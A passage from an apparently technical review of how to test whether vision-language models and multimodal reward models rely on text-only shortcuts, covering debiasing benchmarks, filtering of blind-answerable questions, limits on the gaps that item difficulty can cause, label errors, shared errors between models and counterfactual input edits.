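| RandImg | 55.37 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 41.8 |
| LfF | 39.49 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 42.3 |

Six of the seven methods improved UpDown's VQA-CP score, by between 4.5 and 19.2 points. None gained more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples, and three lost accuracy there. (On an older version of the dataset, LMH gained 1.1 points but lost 5.2 on the easy items.)

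The gap can be misleading by itself. LMH+CSS has by far the smallest gap in the table, but almost all of the reduction comes from a 14.6-point drop on the easy items.

VQA-CP's design is part of the explanation. Its test answers are close to the reverse of its training answers, so a method can do well by avoiding whatever was common in training. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* that some methods answer mostly "yes" when the usual training answer is "no". This is also a shortcut, and it stops working when the answers aren't reversed.

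They also object to the common practice of using the VQA-CP test set to choose which version of a model to report. In their own benchmark, one method, SSL, scored slightly higher than UpDown when they chose the version by its score on the new test data, but 1.2 points lower when they used ordinary validation data to choose.

### Nine test sets for nine kinds of shortcut

Si and colleagues' benchmark, VQA-VS, has a separate test set for each of nine kinds of shortcut. Four kinds use only the question, such as its opening words or its most informative keyword. Two use objects in the picture, and three combine words and objects.

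The researchers assigned items to test sets without using a probe. For the keyword shortcut, they grouped all test questions by the word most strongly associated with the answer. In a group of questions about bananas, for example, most answers about colour might be "yellow". From the groups with lopsided answers, they put the items with the rarest answers, such as "green", into the keyword test set. The training data keeps its natural distribution, so the reversal trick doesn't work.

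UpDown scored 65.2% on ordinary test data and averaged 46.8% on the nine special sets, with a low of 32.4% on the set for opening words. LMH, which had gained about 10 points on VQA-CP, beat UpDown on only three of the nine special sets, by less than a point each time, and lost 8.3 points on ordinary data.

Si and colleagues take the lower scores on all nine sets to mean that the models had learned all nine kinds of shortcut. But rare answers are also harder to learn, because the training data has fewer examples of them. The sets also overlap. For example, 79% of the items in the set for opening words are also in the set for key objects, so a low score on either doesn't show which shortcut caused it.

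They recommend the difference between ordinary and special test scores as a measure of robustness, making the same assumption as Liu and colleagues. By that measure, LXMERT, the best model in the study, is no more robust than UpDown, since the difference is about 18 points for both. Yet LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, beat UpDown on all nine sets, by 6.9 points on average. The difference doesn't change when a model improves equally on both kinds of data.

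### Removing everything a model can answer blind

Another approach is to remove the questions that text-only models can answer. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions about images, began by filtering such questions out of the older MMMU. Newer models still answer nearly half of MMMU-Pro without the images.

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean, which repeats the filtering for whichever models someone wants to compare:

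1. Give each model the whole benchmark without images, using the normal prompt, which had produced more correct answers than an open request to guess.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answers correctly.
3. Test all the models, with images, on what is left.

An optional further step trains a text-only model to catch remaining patterns, but the paper's own test did not include it. Each model serves as a probe when run without the image, and B-Clean keeps only the items that all the probes get wrong.

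They applied it to three models from 2025. The last three columns give accuracy with images, in percent, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
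| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped ranks on the first two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were nearly tied both before and after, and the final 2-point difference is about ten questions, which could easily be chance. The change on MMMU-Pro matters more because GPT-5.1 lost an 8-point lead.

### How much would guessing remove?

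Step 2 removes lucky guesses along with questions that the text gives away. If a question has k options, a model that guesses at random gets it wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Three independent guessers therefore remove this share of a benchmark:

removed = 1 − (1 − 1/k)³

| Options | One guesser | Three guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 27.1% |

Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as a four-option test, though it also has a ten-option version. With four options, guessing alone could account for most of the 75% of questions that B-Clean removed, but with ten it would account for only about a third of them. The other two benchmarks mostly have five options, so B-Clean would remove about half of each even if the models guessed at random.

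On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions correctly without the images, Gemini-2.5-Pro 468 and Gemini-3-Pro 335. Removing every question that at least one model answered correctly left 240, close to the 219 or so expected if the models' successes were unrelated. If the text gave away the answers to a fixed set of questions, the three models should mostly have succeeded on the same ones, and many more questions would be left. Each model did much better than chance, but whatever helped one of them on a given question seems to have helped the others very little.

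If the models' successes on MMMU-Pro were unrelated, about 251 questions would be left. 428 were left, so the models did tend to succeed on the same questions.

Purely random guesses shrink the test set but don't make the remaining questions harder, since they remove easy and hard ones alike. They therefore don't explain the steep fall in GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA.

### A score below chance

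*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives 22.0% as the accuracy of random guessing on the full benchmark. At that rate, guessing would get about 53 of the 240 remaining questions right. GPT-5.1 got 37 right (15.4%), and a random guesser would do that badly only about one time in a hundred. If all the remaining questions had five options, chance would be 20%, and a guesser would do that badly about one time in twenty. GPT-5.1's score is therefore probably below chance, though the evidence isn't overwhelming. The two Gemini models scored almost exactly at chance.

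If GPT-5.1 simply couldn't use microscope images, we would expect it to score about 22%. It could score lower for at least three reasons.

GPT-5.1 may have repeated the answers it gave without the image. B-Clean keeps only the questions it got wrong that way, so repeating an answer is always wrong. If GPT-5.1 always ignored the image and answered consistently, it would score zero. The low score would then be evidence that it relies on text, but the score doesn't determine how much. GPT-5.1 would score 15.4% if it repeated its earlier answer on 30% of the questions and guessed on the rest, or if it repeated itself on 69% and got half of the others right.

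Selecting questions this way doesn't necessarily produce such a low result. Under the same rule, GPT-5.1 still answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so it repeated a wrong blind answer on at most a third of them.

Another possibility is that the wrong options are unusually attractive to language models. When Burgess and colleagues first had a language model turn biologists' questions into multiple-choice form, GPT-4o answered 93% of them without the images. They then set up a loop in which one model answered a question blind and explained how it had done so, and another rewrote the question and its wrong options to defeat that strategy. The loop stopped when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both failed. (Questions that never passed kept their earlier wording.)

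The rewriting reduced every tested model's accuracy with images by 35% to 41% of its earlier value, with the largest drop for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, also made by OpenAI, might choose the same wrong options. However, o1, another OpenAI model, had the smallest drop of the seven models compared.

The remaining questions may also include many with wrong or debatable official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that knows the subject will tend to miss the question with and without the image, so the filter keeps it. The biologists who wrote the questions checked the final versions, which should have limited such errors. But the questions are hard even for specialists. Biologists given three minutes per question scored 50.3% on questions that others had written.

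The answers Asadi and colleagues collected could help separate these explanations. If GPT-5.1 usually chose the same wrong option with and without the image, while the Gemini models chose different ones, repetition would be the likely cause. If all three models chose the same wrong option, attractive wording or a wrong official answer would be more likely. One could also filter the benchmark with only the two Gemini models and then test GPT-5.1, so that its own mistakes without the image wouldn't affect which questions it is tested on.

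Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores allow only relative comparisons among the models used for the cleaning. Another model may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the images, which would give it an unfair advantage.

### Comparing a filter with random removal

Brown and colleagues kept their filter separate from the models they tested. For VSI-Bench, the benchmark of spatial questions about videos, they removed 54% of the questions with handwritten rules. One rule targeted questions about objects close to the average size for their category, because a model can guess those sizes without the video. They compared the result with that of removing the same number of questions at random.

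After the questions were filtered by hand, the accuracy of the video model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The advantage of having the video therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing questions at random left the advantage at 12.4 points on average, so the increase depended on which questions were removed. An automatic filter based on a text-only probe raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Of the seven models tested on the hand-filtered set, only the two that had done best without the video showed a large increase.

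Removing the 100 MMMU questions on which a text-only model had gained most from training on the rest of the test raised the advantage of having the image from 6.7 to 7.5 points for the model tested. This increase could be due to chance, since 1,000 random removals of the same size gave advantages from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

Their VSI-Bench filter also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. They acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned, and they did not rerun their text-only probe on the pruned set.

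## Gaps without reliance, and reliance without a gap

A gap means the full model tends to fail where the probe fails. A shared shortcut would cause this, but so would items that are hard for both models, wrong labels, or faults both models inherited from a common starting point. Difficulty can produce only a limited gap, so a large enough gap rules it out as the sole cause. The other causes are harder to distinguish from reliance, and doing so usually requires another experiment.

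### The largest gap that difficulty can produce

Suppose every item has two options and is either easy or hard. Both models get all the easy items right and guess on the hard ones, and neither uses a shortcut. If e is the share of easy items, the probe's accuracy is:

p = e + (1 − e)/2

so e = 2p − 1. The probe fails only on hard items, so the full model guesses on the whole shortcut-fail subset and gets half of it right: f = 1/2. The shortcut-success subset contains all the easy items plus the hard ones on which the probe guessed correctly, which make up a share 1 − p of the test set. The full model gets all of the easy items and half of those hard ones right:

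s = ( (2p − 1) + (1 − p)/2 ) / p = (3p − 1) / (2p)

gap = s − f = (2p − 1) / (2p)

With 100 items and p = 0.6, there are 20 easy items and 80 hard ones. The probe gets 60 right. The full model gets 40 of those 60 right (66.7%) and 20 of the 40 that the probe gets wrong (50%), so the gap is 16.7 points.

Items of medium difficulty can't raise the gap above this limit, as long as neither model does worse than chance on any item and, on any given item, whether one model answers correctly is independent of whether the other does. The limit rises with the probe's accuracy, to 28.6 points at p = 0.7 and 37.5 at p = 0.8.

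Both models have the same accuracy in this example. If the full model is more accurate than the probe, the limit is multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − p). For the earlier example of 400 pairs, with p = 0.60 and a = 0.69, the limit is 12.9 points, far below the gap of 40. If the probe is more accurate, the limit is (2a − 1)/(2p). So for a given full model, difficulty can produce the largest gap when the probe is equally accurate, and that gap is at most (2a − 1)/(2a).

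This makes it possible to test the gaps in the reward-model study without knowing how accurate each probe was:

| Transfer | Full model's accuracy | Largest gap from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback to POVID | 89.5% | 44.1 points |
| RLHF-V to POVID | 75.0% | 33.3 points |
| VLFeedback to RLHF-V | 69.0% | 27.5 points |
| RLHF-V to VLFeedback | 67.5% | 25.9 points |
| POVID to VLFeedback | 60.0% | 16.7 points |
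| POVID to RLHF-V | 47.8% | 0 points |
| Average | 68.1% | 24.6 points |

Li and colleagues measured an average gap of 39.5 points, about 15 more than difficulty could produce even with the least favourable probes. Their largest gap, 57.5 points, is above every limit in the table. Their smallest, 14.2 points, could come from difficulty alone on most of the transfers.

### The same test for language inference

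With three labels, guessing succeeds a third of the time. Replacing 1/2 with a general chance level c gives this limit when the full model is the more accurate one:

largest gap = (p − c)(1 − a) / ( p(1 − p) )

A gap exceeds this limit exactly when the probe scores below chance on the items the full model gets wrong. If those items were merely hard, the probe would score at chance or better on them.

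For the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI, the limits are 23.3, 21.6 and 20.6 points, and the measured gaps were 23.0, 21.3 and 20.7. The probe was right on 33–35% of the items these models got wrong, which is what guessing would give. Difficulty could therefore account for the SNLI gaps, but only in the extreme case where the probe has no useful clue on any item that a full model misses. Liu and colleagues' experiment, which removed training examples with telltale patterns, is better evidence that such patterns misled models on SNLI.

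The MultiNLI gaps are too large for this explanation. On the test set with the same genres as the training data, it can account for gaps of at most 23.2, 21.4 and 19.0 points, but the measured gaps were 29.5, 26.9 and 23.5. The probe was right on only 28–29% of the items the full models got wrong, so something was leading it to wrong answers on those items.

### What larger gaps require

The gap can exceed the limit only if at least one of the models is systematically wrong on some items, for example because a shortcut points to the wrong answer. If only the probe is systematically wrong and the full model performs at chance on those items, the gap can reach 50 points. A larger gap requires the full model to do worse than chance on the shortcut-fail subset. In the transfer with the 57.5-point gap, the full model got at most 42.5% of that subset right.

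A model can be systematically wrong without using a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on complete multiple-choice legal questions. When several models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions and tempting wrong options. If the worse answer in a preference pair is tempting in this way, both the full model and the probe could choose it.

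### Matching items on difficulty

One control is to compare the full model's accuracy on the two subsets only among items of similar difficulty. In the example with 20 easy and 80 hard items, the gap is 16.7 points overall but zero within both the easy and the hard items.

This needs a measure of difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) uses the share of models, other than the one under study, that answer an item correctly. With four models, this measure has only four possible values, but the models' successes were correlated at 0.40–0.52 across pairs, so difficulty was partly shared between models.

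Such a measure can also hide reliance. If the other models use the same shortcut, the items where that shortcut fails will look hard, and matching on difficulty will remove the differences the split is meant to find.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) encountered both sides of this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which studies whether language models make the same mistakes. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. When they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the correlations between models' errors shrank, and some became slightly negative. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated, because the method attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies'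 models to the estimate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect of difficulty. More capable models made more similar mistakes, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The two results are compatible because Goel and colleagues wanted to explain why similarity rises with capability, while Jo and colleagues wanted to explain how much similarity there is in the first place, which is closer to the problem of explaining the gap.

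The models used to estimate difficulty for the split should see the images and should not have been trained on the full model's preference data. Jo and colleagues recommend using varied models and checking whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about difficulty.

### Wrong labels

The two subsets depend on the recorded answers. If a recorded answer is wrong, a probe or full model that chooses the better option is marked incorrect.

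Suppose the full model chooses the truly better answer 90% of the time and the probe 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, 100 have their labels reversed at random:

| Result according to the recorded label | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 567 | 3 | 570 |
| Only the full model right | 243 | 7 | 250 |
| Only the probe right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
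| Both wrong | 27 | 63 | 90 |

The full model's recorded accuracy is 570/660 = 86.4% on the shortcut-success subset and 250/340 = 73.5% on the shortcut-fail subset. The gap is about 13 points, but it would be zero if the labels were correct.

The split also concentrates wrong labels in the shortcut-fail subset, where they make up 70 of the 340 pairs (21%), compared with 10% of the whole test set.

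The gap caused by wrong labels grows as the probe and the model become more accurate. If both were perfect, they would be scored right on the 900 pairs with correct labels and wrong on the other 100, and the gap would be 100 points. If the probe's true accuracy were only 60%, the gap in the example would fall to about 6 points. Wrong labels are therefore a bigger problem for splits on data like the training set, where the probe is accurate, than for most splits on new data.

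The number of wrong labels is often hard to determine. According to *VLFeedback* (2024), the paper on the dataset of that name, human annotators agreed with each other on 76% of comparisons between two answers, and with GPT-4V equally often. Many of these disagreements may be matters of taste. If all of them were random mistakes by two equally reliable judges, each judge would be wrong about 14% of the time. Labels with that error rate would give the two models in the example a gap of about 17 points.

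Selecting test items by a model's failures tends to pick out doubtful labels. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed test items whose labels simple classifiers could predict from a language model's internal representations. Annotators had disagreed unusually often about the items that remained. The researchers point out that such disagreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong.

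To control for wrong labels, people who can see the image but not the models' choices should relabel both subsets, or a random sample of each. If they removed only the wrong labels in the shortcut-fail subset of the example, the full model's accuracy there would rise to 243/270 = 90%, while its accuracy on the shortcut-success subset stayed at 86.4%. The gap would then be about −4 points instead of 13, which is also misleading, because the gap is zero when all the labels are corrected and the test set is split again.

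Relabelling can also show that label errors have little effect on a result. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined errors that small models share when they estimate rough quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error per item by only 5.3%.

### Items that the text properly answers

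Some preference pairs can be judged without the picture. If one answer contradicts itself or ignores the question, a good judge can reject it from the text alone, and the designers would want a reward model to do the same. The probe's success on such a pair is therefore not evidence of a shortcut.

Suppose a fifth of the pairs are like this and both models get them right. On the rest, the probe guesses, while the full model uses the picture and is right 80% of the time. The probe's overall accuracy is 60%. The full model is right on 86.7% of the shortcut-success subset and 80% of the shortcut-fail subset, a gap of 6.7 points. The pairs that the text settles are equivalent to the easy items in the difficulty example, so the same limit applies.

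Sensible use of text can also lead to errors, and then the limit no longer holds. Before looking at a dim photograph of a toilet, a model might put the odds at 4 to 1 that the toilet is white rather than green, because most toilets are white. If the photograph favours green by 3 to 1, the combined odds are still 4 to 3 for white. If the toilet is actually green, a model that answers "white" will be wrong, and so will the probe. The model relies on the text in the causal sense, since different expectations would have changed its answer, but it has weighed the evidence correctly.

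Researchers have studied legitimate success from partial inputs most closely in multiple-choice tests, by giving language models the answer options without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) asked models to guess the missing question. In 43 cases where Llama picked the right option and guessed an answerable question, 42% of the guesses meant the same as the original.

Newer models do this better. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examines the reasoning that models wrote while answering without the question. On ARC, a test of school science, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it got the item right, but only 9% of the time if it got the item wrong. Correct answers also involved fewer shallow cues, such as picking the number that looked "messiest". The written reasoning passed three standard checks,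 but the researchers treat it only as soft evidence of how a model reached its answer.

*BenchMarker* (2026) turns this into a check that others can run. The first prompt has a model give its answer, its explanation and its guess at the missing question. The second checks whether the guess matches the original question, or at least whether someone who could answer the guess could also answer the original.

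A reward model used as a probe returns only a score, with no explanation to read. People could instead read the text of each pair and mark the pairs they can decide from the text alone, for a reason the task allows. If the gap is just as large without these pairs, those legitimate reasons don't explain it.

### Models with a common origin

Li and colleagues' probe started from the same weights as the full model, so the two models inherit the same faults.

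Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on a second leaderboard, for models with the same base architecture. A multimodal Llama model and its text-only relative chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. The questions contained no images, so the result doesn't measure how the multimodal model uses them, but it shows how fully such a model can keep the errors of its text-only relative.

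An inherited fault can affect the gap in more than one way. If neither model can interpret a rare word, both may guess, which is a form of shared difficulty. Or the starting model may have a bias against some style of answer that persists in both models. Suppose this bias determines both models' choices on 30% of pairs, and those choices are right 60% of the time. On the remaining pairs, the probe is also right 60% of the time, and the full model is right 70% of the time, independently of the probe. The full model then gets 79% of the shortcut-success subset right and 49% of the shortcut-fail subset, a gap of 30 points. The wording does drive some of the full model's answers here, but the model did not learn to respond that way from the preference data.

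Two models can share errors when no text is involved and neither is missing any input. Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.71 between two image classifiers that both saw the whole picture. If the two were equally accurate and one split the test set for the other, the gap would be 71 points.

Using a probe from another model family helps only partly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activations. Most of the correlation between the models' errors remained when the families differed. It was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, or 0.42 and 0.35 with another kind of classifier. Family names also may not show whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models from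 different companies that agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

Changing the weights and the training data separately is more informative. Suppose the original probe gives a gap of 40 points. A text-only probe from another model family, trained on the same preference pairs, gives 35, and one with the original starting weights, trained on different pairs, gives 15. Most of the gap would then depend on what the probe learned from the training pairs. If the 35 and 15 were swapped, faults inherited from the starting weights would be the better explanation.

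A second full model can also be used to split the test set, as a reference point for the text-only probe. It has the same starting weights, data and images as the first but a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples and the initial scoring layer. The gap it produces shows how much of the full model's pattern of success and failure is repeatable. If the probe produces nearly as large a gap, the text is enough to predict most of that pattern. If the second model's gap is much larger, many of the repeatable errors involve the picture. The comparison works best when the probe and the second model are about equally accurate, because the size of the gap depends on the accuracy of the model that makes the split.

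### Results that would favour reliance

The controls are more useful together because they affect the gap differently depending on which of the possible causes produced it. The table shows the expected change in the gap under each control, assuming the gap has a single cause.

| Control | Text pattern from the training data | Shared difficulty | Wrong labels | Inherited fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
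| Text-only probe trained on different data | shrinks | stays | stays | stays |
| Text-only probe from another family, same data | stays | stays | stays | shrinks |
| Image-only model makes the split | shrinks | stays | stays | shrinks if the fault concerns language |
| Items matched on difficulty | mostly stays | disappears | shrinks | mostly stays |
| Corrected labels | stays | stays | disappears | stays |

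If the model relies on a learned text pattern, the results should match the first column. The case for reliance would be stronger if the gap also exceeded the limit for difficulty and the full model did worse than chance on the shortcut-fail subset after relabelling. Real gaps will often have several causes, so they are more likely to fall partially than to match the clean results in the table. The splitting models should again have similar accuracies, since splitting with a model that guesses produces no gap, whatever the cause.

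An image-only model is easy to build for visual question answering, where it can learn that a picture with a racket usually goes with the answer "tennis". Li and colleagues suggest an image-only branch as one way to extend their training method to other shortcuts. For preference pairs, however, an image-only model would give both answers the same score, because they share a picture. A model that sees the picture and the answers but not the question could still learn many of the same text patterns as the probe from the wording of the answers.

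### Shortcuts that need both parts of the input

A small gap can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues built versions of SNLI that a model could solve perfectly without understanding the text, but a partial-input baseline would not reveal this flaw.

The simplest version has three copies of every item, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the label's name. A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels, but a model that is also given the premise can find the answer there.

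A baseline that sees only the premise would catch that trick, so the researchers also hid the label in a code. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination reveals the label:

| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
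| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each word on its own appears equally often with all three labels. A full model that has learned the code gets every item right on both subsets, so its gap is zero. If the code changes in a new test set, the model's accuracy collapses on both subsets, so there is still no gap.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise to their hypothesis-only model's input raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. They describe this as solving 15% of the "hard" items, since 4.5 points is 15% of the 29.9% that the first model missed. Because this is a net gain, the second model may have solved more than 15% of the hard items but missed some that the first got right.

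One of the newly solved items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with the word "camera" added, the model correctly predicted contradiction. In the full premise, the boy is smiling at the camera, and similar training items paired children smiling at cameras with hypotheses about crying. Feng and colleagues consider the added noun useless to a person. That seems a little too strong, because people tend to smile at cameras, but the word is still poor evidence about whether this boy is crying.

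A full model that uses patterns like this will get some items right that the probe misses, which narrows the gap. In the 400-pair example, the full model gets 45% of the shortcut-fail subset right. If a combined pattern gave it the right answer on 15% of the pairs in that subset and its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, its accuracy on the whole subset would rise to 53%. With no change in the other subset, the gap would fall from 40 points to 32, even though the model would rely on shortcuts more. The rule that Dancette and colleagues found for skateboards and sports works the same way with pictures.

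### Weak probes

A probe can also miss patterns that are entirely in the text. Liu and colleagues compared several classifiers that saw only SNLI's hypotheses. One that used telltale single words got 60.2% of the test items right, one that used patterns of several words got 64.4%, and fastText got 67.2%. Replacing the single-word classifier with fastText would therefore move at least 7% of the items to a different subset, even though the full model and the data stayed the same.

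A weak probe can make the gap much smaller. Suppose a shortcut is right on 60% of two-choice items, and the full model follows it on 40% of all items and answers the rest correctly. A probe that has learned the shortcut perfectly gives a gap of 40 points. A probe that follows it on a random half of the items and guesses on the rest gives about 19. A small gap from a simple probe may be due more to the probe than to the full model, so it is worth trying a stronger probe before concluding that a model uses the image.

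Even a good probe can miss reliance if the full model sees most clearly where the text misleads. A green toilet is more conspicuous than a white one. Suppose the full model copies the probe on 20% of pairs and judges the rest from the picture, with 70% accuracy on the shortcut-success subset and 95% on the shortcut-fail subset. It then gets 76% of both subsets right:

s = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76

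f = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

The gap is zero, although a fifth of the answers come from the text.

### Shortcuts that still work on the new data

If a text pattern is nearly always right on the new data too, the shortcut-fail subset, as on POVID's own test set, is too small to give a reliable gap. A full model that follows the pattern will also score highly, which looks like evidence that it generalizes well.

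Li and colleagues define a text-only shortcut as a pattern that works on data like the training set and fails elsewhere. A pattern that held in all three of their datasets would not count as a shortcut, but a reward model that followed it would still not be using the picture. Their VLFeedback model, which did well on POVID, may be an example of such a model.

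## Testing reliance by changing the input

The gap compares how a model does on two groups of unaltered items. A claim about reliance concerns what the model would answer if an item were different, so testing it means changing the item. In the duck example, one could keep the question and both answers but swap the photograph for one of a woman reading a newspaper by a pond, with bicycles behind her. This makes answer B correct. A model that uses the picture should switch to B, while one that prefers whichever answer has less scenery will still pick A, because the text is the same.

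The opposite test keeps the content and changes the cue, as Liu and colleagues do with formatting and wordiness in DynaCF. A model that judges content should barely change its preference. They measure shifts in the model's preference and count how often it ranks the rejected answer higher after the edit. This count includes pairs that the model ranked wrongly before the edit, so it should be compared with the original ranking. They acknowledge that an edit may remove useful information or leave some of the cue in place.

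### Rewriting the context

Srikanth and Rudinger changed the context in two language tasks, SNLI and defeasible inference. In defeasible inference, a model reads a premise, a hypothesis that may or may not be true, and an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, the update "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that he is eating.

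In both datasets, part of the input contains clues to the answer. RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, got 70% of SNLI's test items right from the hypothesis alone and 65% of the other dataset's test items right from the update alone. With the whole input, it got 91% and 82% right.

The researchers picked items that at least one of two simple models had labelled correctly. One model was the partial-input RoBERTa, and the other was a fastText classifier that receives the whole item but only counts words and short phrases. They then rewrote the context to change the correct label. One SNLI hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. For the other task, they rewrote the hypothesis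 and kept the premise and the update.

One researcher edited all 600 items by hand, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. They agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for the other task. The table shows how often the full RoBERTa model, which had not trained on any edited items, gave the new label.

| Original label | New label | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
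| entailment | neutral | 50 | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 50 | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 50 | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 50 | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 50 | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 50 | 78% |
| more likely | less likely | 150 | 75% |
| less likely | more likely | 150 | 76% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy is 73% on SNLI and about 75% on the other task. A model that used only the unedited sentence would give the same answer as before, so RoBERTa can't have relied on that sentence alone for most of these items. It may still have done so for some. In the task with two labels, every wrong answer is the old label, so the model kept the old label about a quarter of the time.

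Clues alone don't easily explain the weak result for neutral to entailment. RoBERTa often kept predicting "neutral" there, but it moved from neutral to contradiction 78% of the time, and the hypotheses in both rows came from the same kind of item. Entailment may be harder to recognise, because a premise has to support every detail of a hypothesis to entail it, while one conflicting detail is enough to contradict it. The 42% is also uncertain, since with 50 items its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 56%.

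The word-counting model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the others, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger ran it to check that the edits hadn't added words that give the new label away. The low scores are reassuring, but they are partly due to how the items were selected. Many were included because this model had solved their original versions, and it is now wrong wherever it repeats its old answer.

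Because of these results, Srikanth and Rudinger treat strong partial-input baselines only as warning signs. They say that the models overcame the clues in many cases but not all. They also say that real inference requires using the whole input, but they don't claim that using it is sufficient. The accuracies are also the best of five training runs. Without similar edits to items that have no clues, we can't tell how many of the errors came from the clues and how many from difficult sentences.

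### Why a low training loss doesn't settle the question

Even a loss close to the lowest possible doesn't show that a model uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model can ignore the image and still come within I(A;V|Q) of the lowest possible loss, where I(A;V|Q) is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

Suppose 90% of the buses in the training pictures are red and the rest are blue. A model that reads the colour from the picture can reach zero loss, while one that ignores the picture does best by always giving "red" a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33. The difference between the two losses is I(A;V|Q), which is 0.33 here. If 99% of the buses are red, I(A;V|Q) is only 0.06.

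The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

1. Suppose a model knows c and predicts the distribution r. Its expected loss is the uncertainty that remains about the answer given c, plus the KL from the true distribution given c to r. The best prediction is therefore the true distribution, which makes the KL zero.
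2. A model that uses the image knows both Q and V. A model that ignores it has to predict the same distribution for every image, so it effectively knows only Q.
3. Their lowest possible losses are therefore H(A|Q,V) and H(A|Q), which differ by I(A;V|Q).

To describe how much a model's answers depend on the image, they define its grounding:

G = average of KL( p(·|Q,V) ‖ p(·|Q,V′) )

Here V and V′ are two images drawn independently from those paired with the same question, and p is the model's distribution over answers. G is zero exactly when the answers never change with the image. If I(A;V|Q) is small but positive, some models with G = 0 have almost the same loss as some with G > 0. The researchers point out that the proof doesn't show that training produces models that ignore the image.

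The accuracy gained from adding an image depends on the model and on lucky guesses, so it can't replace I(A;V|Q). In one benchmark, the gain for five chatbots ranged from 1 to 77 points across ten subject areas. G is closer to a test of reliance because it compares a model's answers to the same question with different images. But it counts any change in the answer, including a change from right to wrong, so a practical test also requires the right answer for each new image.

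### Removing the image

The easiest intervention is to remove the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) did this with 540 images, each with an existing question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions per image, three building on the existing question or on simpler sub-questions and the fourth based on the image alone. The table gives average accuracy on the new questions, in percent.

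| Model | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8 | 6.0 | 44.8 points |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 26.9 | 3.7 | 23.2 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 24.4 | 5.0 | 19.4 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 23.4 | 4.1 | 19.3 points |
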